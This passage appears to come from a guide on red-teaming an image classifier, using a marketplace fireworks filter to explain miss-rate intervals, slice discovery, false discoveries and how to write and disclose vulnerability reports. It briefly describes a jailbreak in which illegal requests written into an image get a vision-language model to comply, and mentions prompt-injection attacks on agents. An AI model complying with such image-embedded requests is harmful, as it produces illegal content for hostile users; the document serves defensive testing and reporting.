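The filter missed 45% of the packaged pictures, but with a different set of 160 pictures from the same generator and prompts, the figure might have been 41% or 50%. A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the rate the team would find with an unlimited supply of such pictures. If many teams repeated the test and each calculated a 95% interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain that rate.

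A common choice is the Wilson interval, which Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) set out in *Performance metrics in machine learning*:

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed miss rate, *n* is the number of pictures, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the packaged pictures, *p* is 0.45 and *n* is 160, so the interval is (0.462 ± 0.078) / 1.024, or 37.5% to 52.7%.

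The formula finds every true miss rate that would make the observed rate, *p*, unsurprising. If the true rate is *θ*, the rates observed in samples of *n* pictures have a standard deviation of √(*θ*(1 − *θ*)/*n*). The interval contains every *θ* that differs from *p* by at most 1.96 of these standard deviations. At the upper end, 52.7%, the standard deviation is 3.9 percentage points, so the observed 45% is 1.96 standard deviations lower.

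A simpler formula, *p* ± 1.96 · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), uses the observed rate to calculate the standard deviation. When a team finds no misses, this formula gives an interval of 0 to 0%, as if the filter were perfect. For 0 misses in 50 pictures, the Wilson interval is 0 to 7.1%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that the Wilson interval is more reliable, particularly for small samples.

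The US Food and Drug Administration requires companies seeking approval for medical devices with AI to provide confidence intervals, according to André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*. They tested methods of calculating intervals on 24 medical imaging tasks and found that reliable intervals required from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the task and the measure. An interval's width typically shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. The team would need about 640 valid pictures to narrow the packaged interval from 15 percentage points to about 8.

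The Wilson formula also assumes that the pictures are independent, but pictures from the same prompt often resemble each other. Suppose the packaged pictures came from 20 prompts, with eight valid pictures from each. In the extreme case where the filter always catches or misses all eight together, the team has only 20 independent observations, and the interval widens to between 26% and 66%. The right interval is probably narrower than this but wider than the original one.

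A cluster bootstrap can estimate the uncertainty in the miss rate. A program draws 20 prompts at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the miss rate from their pictures. It does this thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Baygin and colleagues apply this method to an invented study with 700 measurements from only 10 people.

None of these intervals covers the possible gap between generated pictures and real photographs.

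### From the test mix to the expected mix

The pooled miss rate of 20.1% has the narrowest interval in the table, but it is based on a mix of pictures unlike the one on the marketplace. The team chose to make equal numbers of plain pictures and drawings. If it added 1,000 valid packaged pictures and the filter missed 45% of them too, the pooled rate would rise to 33.4% even though the filter hadn't changed.

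To estimate the miss rate in use, the team weights each condition by its expected share of real listings:

expected miss rate = sum of (share of listings × miss rate)

Suppose that 80% of real fireworks listings have plain photographs, 10% dim ones, 8% packaged ones, 1% drawings and 1% noisy pictures, and that the filter misses each kind as often as it did in the test. The expected miss rate is then

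0.80 × 4.2% + 0.10 × 15% + 0.08 × 45% + 0.01 × 20% + 0.01 × 20% = 8.9%

The operator can also use this calculation to decide what to repair. Of 10,000 fireworks listings, the filter would miss about 337 plain ones, 150 dim ones, 360 packaged ones, 20 drawings and 20 noisy ones. Packaged fireworks make up 8% of the listings but about 41% of the misses. Reducing the miss rate for packaged fireworks to that of the plain pictures would lower the overall rate from 8.9% to 5.6%. Catching every drawing would lower it by only 0.2 percentage points.

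Sampling error alone gives the 8.9% estimate a 95% interval of about 6.4% to 11.3%. Nearly nine tenths of the variance comes from the plain pictures, because they have so much weight in the estimate and the filter missed only eight of them. With 1,000 valid plain pictures and the same miss rate, the margin would shrink from about 2.4 percentage points to 1.3. A team that wants an overall estimate should therefore test many ordinary pictures, even though it will find more failures elsewhere.

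The shares may be wrong too. If packaged fireworks were 20% of fireworks listings and plain ones 68%, the expected miss rate would be 13.8%. Estimating the shares from listings the filter has already caught would bias them, because those listings leave out the pictures it misses. In the example, packaged fireworks make up 8% of all fireworks listings but would make up only about 5% of the caught ones. A random sample of all listings avoids this bias, though somebody may have to look through thousands to find enough fireworks.

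### Attack success rate

Unlike a miss rate, the attack success rate leaves out pictures that the filter would have missed anyway:

attack success rate = images correct before the attack but wrong after it / images correct before the attack

Suppose the 150 noisy pictures were made by adding grain to plain pictures, and the filter caught 144 of the originals. Once the grain is added, it misses 25 of those 144 and five of the six it had already missed. The miss rate is 30 / 150, or 20%, but the attack success rate is 25 / 144, or 17%. The drawings have no earlier versions, so the team can report only their miss rate.

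When each picture gets several altered versions, the rate also depends on whether the team counts pictures or versions. *DecisionRobust* (2026) reports both. For example, if the team makes five altered versions of each of the 182 plain pictures the filter caught, and 90 of the 910 versions get through, the success rate per version is 10%. The success rate per picture is also 10% if those 90 versions come from 18 pictures, but it is 49% if they come from 90 different pictures.

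Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in an experiment with language models. On average, a single try succeeded about 20% of the time under most of the models' settings. But settings that made the output more random spread the successes over more prompts, so the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose.

Comparing two classifiers is harder because each may get different images right before the attack, as *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) points out. Suppose one filter catches 182 of the 190 plain pictures and an attack then gets 60 of those through, a success rate of 33%. A weaker filter catches only 120, and the attack gets 30 of those through, a success rate of 25%. The weaker filter looks more robust even though it catches only 90 of the 190 pictures after the attack, compared with 122 for the stronger one. The team should also report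 the share of all pictures that each filter catches after the attack, which *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) calls adversarial accuracy.

An attack's success also depends on how much it is allowed to change a picture, so *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes curves that show accuracy over a range of limits on that change.

Some teams let a program decide whether each attack succeeded, for example by checking whether an altered picture still shows fireworks. If the true success rate is *a*, and the program counts a share *h* of the real successes and wrongly counts a share *f* of the failures as successes, the measured rate will on average be

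*h* · *a* + *f* · (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true failure rate of 50%, and the program that checks for failures is right 80% of the time on each. It still measures 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistake on each. The program flags a share *h* of real failures and a share *f* of non-failures, with *h* = 0.76 and *f* = 0.16 for the first system, and *h* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.30 for the second. If people check a sample from each system to estimate *h* and *f*, the team can correct the measured rate by calculating (measured rate − *f*) / (*h* − *f*), which gives 50% in both cases.

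### Which part of the model failed?

The fireworks table shows which pictures the filter misses, but it can't show whether some part of the model for handling packaging is broken. "Part of a model" can mean a label, an input condition, a stage of the pipeline around the network, or a layer inside it, and the evidence needed to locate a failure differs for each.

| Part | How to isolate it | Evidence needed |
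|---|---|---|
| A label | Compare the correct and predicted labels for every image | More errors for that label than for others on comparable, valid images |
| An input condition | Make pairs of pictures that differ only in that condition | The classifier's answers change within the pairs, and again on new pairs |
| A pipeline stage | Save the output of every stage, and bypass or replace one stage at a time | The failure disappears without the stage and returns with it |
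| An internal layer | Replace some of the layer's values with those from a matching picture | The answer changes much more often than with equally large replacements elsewhere |

The usual tool for seeing which labels a classifier mixes up is a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each correct label and a column for each predicted one. If the marketplace's classifier also has labels for toys, candles and food, the matrix might show that most missed fireworks are labelled "toys". Görtler, Wongsuphasawat and colleagues (2022) warn in *NEO* that correct answers can outnumber errors so heavily that important confusions are hard to see, and that this gets worse as a model improves. Leaving out the correct answers and showing each error as a share of its row makes the confusions easier to spot.

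Two errors with the same wrong label may have different causes. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) describes a gaze-direction classifier that had never learned to recognise eyes looking at the centre. For this same reason, it labelled some pictures of such eyes "top centre" and others "top left". It labelled other pictures "top centre" for an unrelated reason.

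**Input conditions.** Packaged fireworks may also be smaller in the picture than plain ones, stand on shop shelves or have printed text beside them. To isolate the effect of packaging, the team can make 20 pairs of pictures that show the same firework in the same place, with and without packaging. Suppose the filter catches only the unpackaged version in nine pairs, catches only the packaged version in one, and gives the same answer for both versions in the other ten. If packaging made no difference, the ten pairs with different answers would be like ten coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as nine to one, in either direction, would have about a 2% chance. Statisticians call this comparison McNemar's test. The team can then make further pairs with blank wrappers or clear plastic to find out which feature of the packaging matters.

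Many sites shrink, crop and compress an upload before the network receives it, then compare the network's score with a threshold. The team should look at the processed picture that the network receives. If the visible end of a packaged rocket has become a few blurred pixels, the team can feed in a sharp close-up instead. If the filter then catches the rocket, the shrinking is a likely cause.

The scores help to test the threshold. If most of the missed pictures score between 0.40 and 0.49 and the threshold is 0.5, a lower threshold would catch them, but it would also cause more false alarms. If they score 0.02, no practical threshold would catch them.

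Locating a failure in the network's internal layers requires white-box access. The team takes a pair of pictures in which the filter catches the plain one and misses the packaged one, and records the network's internal values for both. It then reruns the packaged picture, replacing some of one layer's values with those from the plain picture. Replacing all of a layer's values can't locate the failure in a network where each layer feeds only the next, because the later layers then receive exactly what they received from the plain picture. The team therefore has to replace small groups of values and compare the effects across groups, layers and many pairs.

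Even a clear result from a replacement test shows only where the network carries the difference between the two pictures. The layer may be passing on an error from earlier in the network, or the training data may have contained no pictures of packaged fireworks. In the second case, the operator might repair the filter by adding such pictures, without identifying a layer. Highlighted pictures from saliency tools are weaker evidence than this test.

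### Slice discovery

The team chose the five conditions itself, and the filter may have weaknesses that don't correspond to any one of them. For example, it might miss fireworks with cartoon characters on them, whatever the light or packaging. A slice is a group of images that share a describable property, and slice discovery methods search for slices on which a classifier makes unusually many errors.

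*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes classifiers that look for collapsed lungs in X-rays but rely on chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. These classifiers often miss collapsed lungs in patients who have not yet had a drain, which could be fatal. Hospital records may not list which X-rays show a drain, in which case nobody can simply sort the images by whether they show one and compare error rates.

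Their method, Domino, works in three steps:

1. A model such as CLIP turns each picture into a list of numbers that is comparable with those for pieces of text.
2. A program groups pictures that have similar numbers, similar correct labels and similar predictions from the classifier. Pictures in a group therefore tend to look alike and to fail in the same way.
3. The program describes each group with the text whose numbers are closest.

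Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases with known weak slices, which they built from photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some cases the slice was rare in the training data, in some the correct label was correlated with another feature, and in others the slice had many wrong labels. Domino found the slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and named it exactly in 35%.

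Later methods differ mainly in where the descriptions come from. *CASPER* (2026) describes one called LADDER, which averages the numbers separately for a label's correctly classified and misclassified pictures, then looks for sentences that match the difference between the two averages. For the fireworks, such a sentence might mention plastic wrapping. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) combines medical images with written reports and other records, so it can use facts such as the patient's age group or the angle of the scan. Other researchers choose a list of possible descriptions in advance, as in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025). This makes it clearer which new pictures to collect for retraining, but the search can't find weaknesses outside the list.

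A cluster that contains only failures has an error rate of 100%, so a method must also count similar pictures that the model gets right. *VISLIX* (2025), which deals with models that locate objects, groups the errors, then adds nearby correct detections to each group before calculating its error rates. *GH-ESD* (2025) proposes possible causes of failure, links them to regions of the pictures and tests statistically whether they affect performance.

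Slice discovery usually needs pictures that were not in the classifier's training data. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) explains that classifiers often get nearly all their training pictures right, which leaves too few errors to group. A red team's generated pictures are new to the classifier, but a slice found in them may reflect a recurring pattern in the generator's output.

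### Do people understand the slices?

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could use slices to work out where a model fails. They trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object for the study, including giraffes and broccoli. Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning or computer vision each saw 12 slices of 20 pictures. For each slice, the students described a group of pictures on which they thought the model did badly. The slices came from Domino, from a similar method called PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of the model's errors.

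The researchers then collected up to 40 photographs matching each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that object in general. They could not find enough photographs for some descriptions, which left 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the slices | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
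| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Slices that seemed to make sense were no more likely to be informative than others. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the methods pick out the failures within a group and leave out its successes. For example, a slice might show 18 giraffes behind fences that the model missed, even though it recognises most giraffes behind fences.

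People also interpreted the same slice differently. Three people saw each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of them, all three descriptions differed. The study was small and its participants were students, but a red team still has good reason to treat a description as a hypothesis. If someone concludes from a slice that the filter misses fireworks with cartoon characters, the team should generate new images of fireworks with and without cartoon characters and compare the miss rates.

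### False discoveries

The more slices a team compares, the more likely one is to look weak by chance. Researchers often test for this by calculating a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the slice is really no worse than the rest. Many call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05. At that threshold, a team that tests 20 slices, none of them really worse, will make one false discovery on average. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) calculates the chance of at least one false discovery as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, if the tests are independent.

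Programs can compare tens of thousands of slices. If each picture either has or lacks ten features, and a slice can require, exclude or ignore each feature, there are 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 possible slices. At the 0.05 significance level, nearly 3,000 of them could look weak by chance.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. It limits the chance of even one false discovery to 5%, but it can also miss real weaknesses. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false discoveries among the slices the team reports. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit, which is its rank divided by the number of tests, times 0.05. It finds the largest p-value that doesn't exceed its limit, then reports that slice and every slice with a smaller p-value. *Empirical Likelihood-Based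 Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses this procedure to find groups of people for whom a model performs differently.

Suppose the team tests 20 slices of the fireworks pictures and gets these six smallest p-values, with all the others above 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0125 |
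| 6 | 0.040 | 0.0150 |

The team would report six slices without a correction, four with Benjamini–Hochberg, and one with Bonferroni, which lowers the significance threshold to 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025.

Corrections for multiple comparisons work only if the team counts all its tests. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that choosing the measure, threshold or subgroup after seeing the data adds tests that nobody counts. If a team tries five thresholds and reports only the one at which packaging looks worst, it has still made five comparisons. The team can reduce this problem by writing down its choices beforehand and reporting every result.

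*SubROC* (2025) searches one part of the data for weak slices and tests only those slices on the other part, which greatly reduces the number of tests. It then applies a correction for multiple testing. New data also gives a more accurate estimate of how severe a weakness is. A slice that stands out among many usually does so partly because of a real weakness and partly by chance, so its miss rate tends to be lower on new pictures. A red team can generate a new batch of pictures for each suspected slice, so it has little reason to report the rate from the search.

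### Counting one weakness once

Many misclassified pictures may share a single cause. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, call each wrong answer a failure and each distinct root cause a fault, and argue that failure counts are highly misleading for comparing ways of choosing test pictures. To estimate the number of faults, they extract visual features from the misclassified pictures, simplify those features and group pictures whose simplified features are close together. They estimated 319 faults for a classifier with 10 labels, 690 for one with 100 and 5,801 for one with 1,000.

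They then scored several methods of choosing test pictures by the number of different faults each one revealed. Each method chose 100 pictures from 10,000, so it could reveal at most 100 faults. Their own method revealed about 75, and the five others revealed between 55 and 68. Their method uses CLIP to list ten concepts in each picture. It then chooses pictures based on how often the classifier failed on training pictures with those concepts, along with other information such as the classifier's confidence.

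Retraining a model on repeated failures can also make the repair less effective. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* that language-model agents retrained on 7,132 successful attacks were easier to hijack in three of four tests than agents retrained on 4,282, probably because the larger set mostly repeated the same few tricks.

Grouping works less well for rare causes. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) compared 99 ways of grouping images with known causes of failure. When all causes were equally common, the best method found 96.7% of them, and on average 94.3% of the images in a group shared a cause. When some causes accounted for only 5% to 10% of the images, it still found 90% of the causes, but the groups were more mixed.

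Grouping similar failures gives only a clue to their cause. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (2022) describes a method that groups failed images by appearance, leaving engineers to work out why each group fails. In its examples, the reasons included gaps in the training data, a missing label and a simulator that had produced unlikely faces. Those faces would be a fault in the test, so the team should remove them from the count.

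The team can check whether two groups are duplicates by testing whether the same change fixes both. Suppose a program sorts 72 missed pictures of packaged fireworks into 45 with shiny foil and 27 with cardboard boxes. The team makes new versions of both groups that show more and more of the firework. If the filter starts to catch both kinds once half the firework is visible, the team can record one finding about fireworks hidden by packaging. If the filter still misses the foil pictures when the whole firework is visible, glare from the foil may be a separate weakness.

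## What goes into a vulnerability report?

A vulnerability report records what a red team found, how the team found it and what the operator could do about it. A product manager may use it to decide whether to keep the classifier running, an engineer to decide what to repair first, and a regulator to decide how much to trust the testing. The report can start with a summary, then describe the system tested, the threat model, the test images, the coverage, the findings and the limits, and end with the fixes and the retest.

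### How much detail?

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI, from developers such as OpenAI and Google, security organisations and public databases of AI incidents. The forms ranged from 7 fields, in one of OpenAI's, to 53, in the form from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. The longest form covered 19 kinds of information and the shortest covered 11, so many of the extra fields probably split the same information into smaller pieces.

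The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who find flaws wanted short forms and warned that too many required fields would discourage people from reporting. People who receive reports wanted enough detail to reproduce a flaw, judge its urgency and pass it to the right team. The resulting form, FLARE-AI, has 6 required fields and up to 30 in all. It starts with yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which other fields appear.

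Security researchers tried early versions of the form on real flaws they had found, and their complaints led to changes such as an "unknown" option. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster responses.

FLARE-AI is designed for general-purpose AI and for volunteers who may report only once. A red team working for an operator has less reason to leave things out, but it faces the same conflict between brevity and detail, because the manager wants one page and the engineer wants every prompt. The team can borrow FLARE-AI's solution and write a short core for everyone, with the detail in an annex.

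### Summary, system and threat model

The **summary** is for whoever decides whether the classifier stays in use. It should include the most serious findings, the action the team recommends for each, and any gap in the testing that could change the decision. For example, if nobody has tested the fireworks filter on real photographs, the summary should include that.

The **system description** lets a reader check whether the results apply to the classifier now in use. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and, because local laws differ, the reporter's location. Most of the forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to free text. For a classifier, the team must also give the threshold, the processing applied to each upload and, for a vision-language model, the exact question it was asked.

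The dates of the tests matter too. A company that hosts its own model can change it without customers noticing, and a failure may then be impossible to reproduce. An engineer who can't reproduce a failure needs the test date to check whether the model has changed since then.

The operator uses the **threat model** to decide whether the assumed attacker is worth defending against. For packaged fireworks, the "attacker" may be a shop that photographs its stock in the original packaging without knowing that the packaging affects the filter. If the report describes only skilled evaders, the operator might wrongly give the problem a low priority.

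### How the team made and checked the images

This part helps the reader decide how much to trust the figures. It lists the image generator and its version, the number of prompts and images, who checked the images, and how many they rejected.

Rejected pictures can change the miss rate a lot. The red team made 200 pictures of packaged fireworks and kept 160, of which the filter missed 72, or 45%. Suppose the checkers were too strict and all 40 rejected pictures did show fireworks. The miss rate over all 200 would then be 36% if the filter had caught every rejected picture and 56% if it had missed every one. Either way, the filter would miss packaged fireworks much more often than plain ones, so the finding doesn't depend on the checkers' strictness. This calculation takes a minute and lets the team answer an objection that the supplier is likely to raise.

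### What was and was not tested

Readers tend to assume that a classifier can handle anything the report doesn't mention. If the report leaves out stickers, for example, a manager may assume that the filter can handle them. A coverage table prevents this by listing both the tested and untested areas. For the fireworks filter, it might look like this.

| Area | Status | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
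| Generated pictures in five conditions | Tested on 870 valid pictures from one generator | Whether another generator gives similar results |
| Photographs of real fireworks | Not tested | How often the filter misses fireworks in actual listings |
| Harmless goods in similar packaging | Not tested | How many false alarms a repair would cause |
| Stickers and calculated pixel changes | Not tested | Whether a determined seller could hide plain fireworks |
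| Hidden triggers | Not tested | Whether somebody tampered with the model |

The operator uses this table to decide which test to pay for next. Here the second and third rows take priority because they affect the repair of a weakness the team has already found. They are also cheap, since staff could photograph boxed fireworks and boxed toys in a day.

### Recording a finding

Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that Microsoft's red team describes each attack under the same five headings: the system; the actor (the person the team is imitating); the tactics, techniques and procedures; the weakness that makes the attack possible; and the impact.

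One vulnerability record concerns a vision-language model (VLM) that usually refused written requests for help with illegal activities. The actor is a hostile user, and the technique is to put the request in a picture. The procedure is to write the instructions across an image and send it to the model, which often complied. The weakness is "insufficient VLM safety training", and the impact is the generation of illegal content.

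Separating weakness from impact is useful because an engineer repairs the weakness, while a manager decides how much the impact matters. One attack can also exploit several weaknesses, and one weakness may need several repairs. But describing a weakness as "insufficient safety training" gives an engineer little idea of what to change. The team used the same phrase, apart from the type of model, in its record of an automated phone scam. A better entry describes the conditions under which the system fails and notes if the cause is unknown.

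The scheme also has no heading for how often an attack works. FLARE-AI has fields for this, the evidence, and the steps to reproduce the flaw, so a red team can use the two together.

### Severity

Severity ratings help the operator decide what to repair first, but they combine how likely a failure is with how much damage it does. These are better rated separately, as in FLARE-AI, which has one field for severity and another for prevalence. In its sample report, someone extracted part of the internal weights of OpenAI models, a failure rated as high in severity but uncommon.

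For a classifier, likelihood should reflect the expected number of misses, which depends on both the miss rate and how often people upload each kind of picture. If people are deliberately evading the classifier, the uploads can change quickly, since sellers who learn that packaging gets their pictures past it will use more packaging.

How serious a harm is depends on who suffers it. Academic researchers told Longpre and colleagues that some harms, such as subtle misinformation, look minor for one person but become serious across society. FLARE-AI therefore asks for separate severity ratings for individuals and society. A single missed firework could injure a buyer, while thousands could make the marketplace a regular source of banned goods.

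The team should also not let its confidence in a finding affect either rating. If nobody has tried real photographs, the team should take some and test the classifier on them rather than lower the severity. A lower severity would move the finding down the list.

### Is one score enough?

Security teams often rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. A single score lets an operator with 300 open findings from five teams sort them and set a simple rule, such as repairing everything above 7 within a month. Many companies already have software that uses CVSS scores, and FLARE-AI can provide its severity information in that format.

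The fireworks filter illustrates the problem. In CVSS version 3.1, the base score depends on how an attacker reaches the system, how difficult the attack is, and whether it requires special privileges or another person's help. It also depends on the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, which roughly means leaked data, altered data and lost service. A seller trying to get packaged fireworks past the filter works over the internet, needs only an ordinary account and can do it easily. No data leaks and the site stays up, so only integrity can be affected. If the damage stays within the marketplace's own system, the possible scores are:

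| Rater's view of the damage to integrity | CVSS 3.1 base score |
|---|---|
| None, because no data has changed | 0 |
| Low | 4.3 |
| High | 6.5 |

So the finding could be rated harmless or fairly serious, depending on how the rater applies a category meant for data tampering. The formula doesn't include the miss rate or injuries to buyers. Drawings of fireworks would get the same score as packaged fireworks, although the team expects 18 times as many misses from packaging (360 per 10,000 fireworks listings, compared with 20).

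Multiplying a likelihood from 1 to 5 by a consequence from 1 to 5 can give very different risks the same score. A frequent nuisance (5 × 1) and a rare disaster (1 × 5) both score 5, though few managers would treat them alike.

CVSS is still reasonable for ordinary security flaws around a classifier, such as a stolen password that lets somebody replace the model. For misclassified images, the team should report likelihood and consequence separately and let the operator decide how to combine them. If the operator's software requires a single number, the team can add one beside the two ratings.

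### A record for packaged fireworks

This record follows Microsoft's headings and adds the evidence, the ratings and the next steps.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | The filter misses many fireworks in packaging |
| System | The marketplace's fireworks filter at its usual threshold (version, settings and test dates in the system description) |
| Actor | Any seller, including one who is not trying to avoid the filter |
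| Technique | Photograph the firework partly inside its packaging |
| Weakness | The filter often fails when packaging hides part of the firework. Cause unknown |
| Impact | Banned fireworks stay on sale |
| Evidence | The filter missed 72 of 160 valid generated pictures (45%, 95% interval 37.5 to 52.7%), compared with 8 of 190 plain ones (4.2%) |
| Confirmation | One generator. No second generator or real photographs yet |
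| Likelihood | High. About 360 misses per 10,000 fireworks listings, if 8% of those listings show packaged fireworks |
| Consequence | Serious. A buyer could be injured |
| Open question | Shiny foil (45 misses) and cardboard boxes (27) may be separate weaknesses |
| To reproduce | Prompts, pictures and scores in the restricted annex |
| Suggested fix | Add packaged fireworks to the training pictures |
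| Retest | New packaged pictures, plain pictures and harmless packaged goods |
| Status | Open, with a named person responsible |

The team writes one such record for each finding, no matter how many images it includes. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that near-identical reports could flood a reporting system. The operator's engineers would have the same problem if the team filed a separate record for each of the 72 images in which the classifier missed fireworks.

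Someone outside the team should be able to repeat the test from the record and its annex. Along with the picture, the engineer needs the score it received and the form in which the team uploaded it.

### Limits, fixes and retest

The **limits** section helps readers avoid decisions that the evidence can't support. The most important limits are those that could change the ranking. For example, the estimate of 360 misses would rise to 900 if packaged fireworks made up 20% of fireworks listings instead of 8%. The report should also mention that the 95% interval may be too narrow if many pictures share a prompt. It can leave out general warnings that no test is perfect, because they don't help readers make decisions.

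Microsoft's red team finds risks and leaves the repairs to the product teams, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues. A red team can still suggest a **fix**, but the people who run the classifier know what else a change might break, and they may decide to do nothing. In their critique of AI red teaming, Majumdar and colleagues accept that an organisation need not address every risk its red team identifies. They object to testing without any process for acting on the results, which they call "performative". If the operator accepts a risk, the record should give the reason, the name of the person who decided and a review date.

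The **retest** determines whether the operator can close the finding. It needs new pictures, since the engineers may have trained the repaired filter on the old ones. The team and the operator should agree on a pass mark beforehand. For example, they might require the upper end of the 95% interval for the miss rate to be below 10%. With 160 new valid pictures of packaged fireworks, the filter could miss at most eight, since eight misses put the upper end at 9.6% and nine put it at 10.3%.

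To decide whether to accept a repair, the operator needs to know how it changes the false-alarm rate as well as how many more fireworks listings it catches. Suppose the site has a million listings, 10,000 of them for fireworks, and the repair lowers the miss rate for packaged fireworks to that of plain ones. The filter would catch about 326 more listings. If the repair also raised the false-alarm rate by 0.1 percentage points, moderators would have to open 990 more harmless listings, or about three for each extra fireworks listing caught, which the operator may well accept.

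### What to leave out of the public version

In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the company first and allows time for a repair before publishing. The practice comes from software security, and *Cyber Security; Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2022), from the European standards organisation ETSI, gives general guidance on it. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that disclosure by outsiders has greatly sped up companies' repairs, so an operator's wish to keep a flaw secret permanently deserves some suspicion.

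FLARE-AI sends developers the full technical details and sends incident databases only public information. A red team can divide its report in the same way. The public version can describe the system, the kind of failure, the number of valid pictures, the miss rate and the state of the repair. Until the retest is complete, it should leave out whatever would save an attacker work:

- the altered pictures and any sticker pattern that can be printed
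- the code and settings of a successful search
- the prompts that produced the most misses
- the threshold and the scores of individual pictures

How much it helps to withhold the details depends on the attack. Without the pattern, an attacker would have to repeat a long search to make a working sticker. But anyone can put a firework in a box, and the finding's title already reveals the method. For such a simple failure, the team has to choose between delaying the finding and publishing it in full. Delay makes sense if a repair is weeks away. The case for telling buyers and regulators is much stronger if the operator has refused to repair the filter.

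Other companies may use the same filter. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same flaw. The red-team contract should therefore allow the team to tell the filter's supplier, who can warn its other customers before the public version appears. The team should also state in the report whether anybody has already published the flaw. Recipients consider this critical for deciding what to handle first, but only two of the 12 reporting systems collected this information.

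### Illegal material

For some classifiers, the evidence in a report can itself be illegal. A well-meaning reporter could commit an offence by attaching an image of child sexual abuse as proof, and so could a recipient who keeps it. Longpre and colleagues found that only one of the 12 systems gave guidance on such material.

Child-safety organisations suggested two separate reports for child sexual abuse material. One would contain the evidence and go to a body such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK, following that body's instructions. The other would contain only the model's name and a note that somebody had found a risk, with no pictures or prompts. Some experts also wanted to remove free-text boxes, because a detailed description might itself be unlawful. FLARE-AI goes further by blocking reports that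 involve such material and directing people to the authorities.

An image generator can produce an illegal picture by accident, so a red team should agree on a procedure with its lawyers before testing starts. If this happens, the team should stop the run and must not copy the picture, send it to colleagues or put it in the report's annex. The lawyers and the responsible authority can then advise on what to do with the original file. If an authorised body tested the classifier on real target images, the report can name that body and give the totals it released.

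The public version of the report needs more care for a filter that detects abuse material than it did for fireworks. If the filter misses far more blurred pictures than sharp ones, offenders could learn from the published rates how to evade it. Only the operator and the authorised bodies should receive the detailed results, while the public learns who tested the filter, when, and whether the operator has fixed the faults.

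### Reporting standards

The catalogue of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) contained no finished standard for AI red-team reports when last checked. It listed a planned specification, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, as "under development" at stage 20.00, the stage for newly registered projects, with a start date of 15 April 2025. The specification's scope includes procedures for documenting and reporting findings and covers all types of AI systems, so it would apply to image classifiers. Another project at the same stage concerns the data that AI incident reports should contain. ISO/IEC (2025), an overview of AI testing in the same series as the planned specification, is already available and adapts existing software-testing standards to AI.

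In January, ETSI (2026) announced EN 304 223, a finished European standard that sets out 13 principles for securing AI systems, from design to the end of their use. It covers systems with deep neural networks, which includes most modern image classifiers, but it isn't meant for models that exist only for research. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it.

Three principles in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) are relevant to a red-team report: documenting data, models and prompts; testing and evaluation; and regular updates and repairs. But the standard deals with security, and it defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs. That definition covers a seller who wraps fireworks to get them past the filter, but not a shop that innocently photographs its boxed stock, though the filter makes the same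 mistake and the buyer runs the same risk. An operator who tests only for attacks could therefore overlook innocent photos, which are the more common cause of the failure.

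## What helps non-specialists act on the report?

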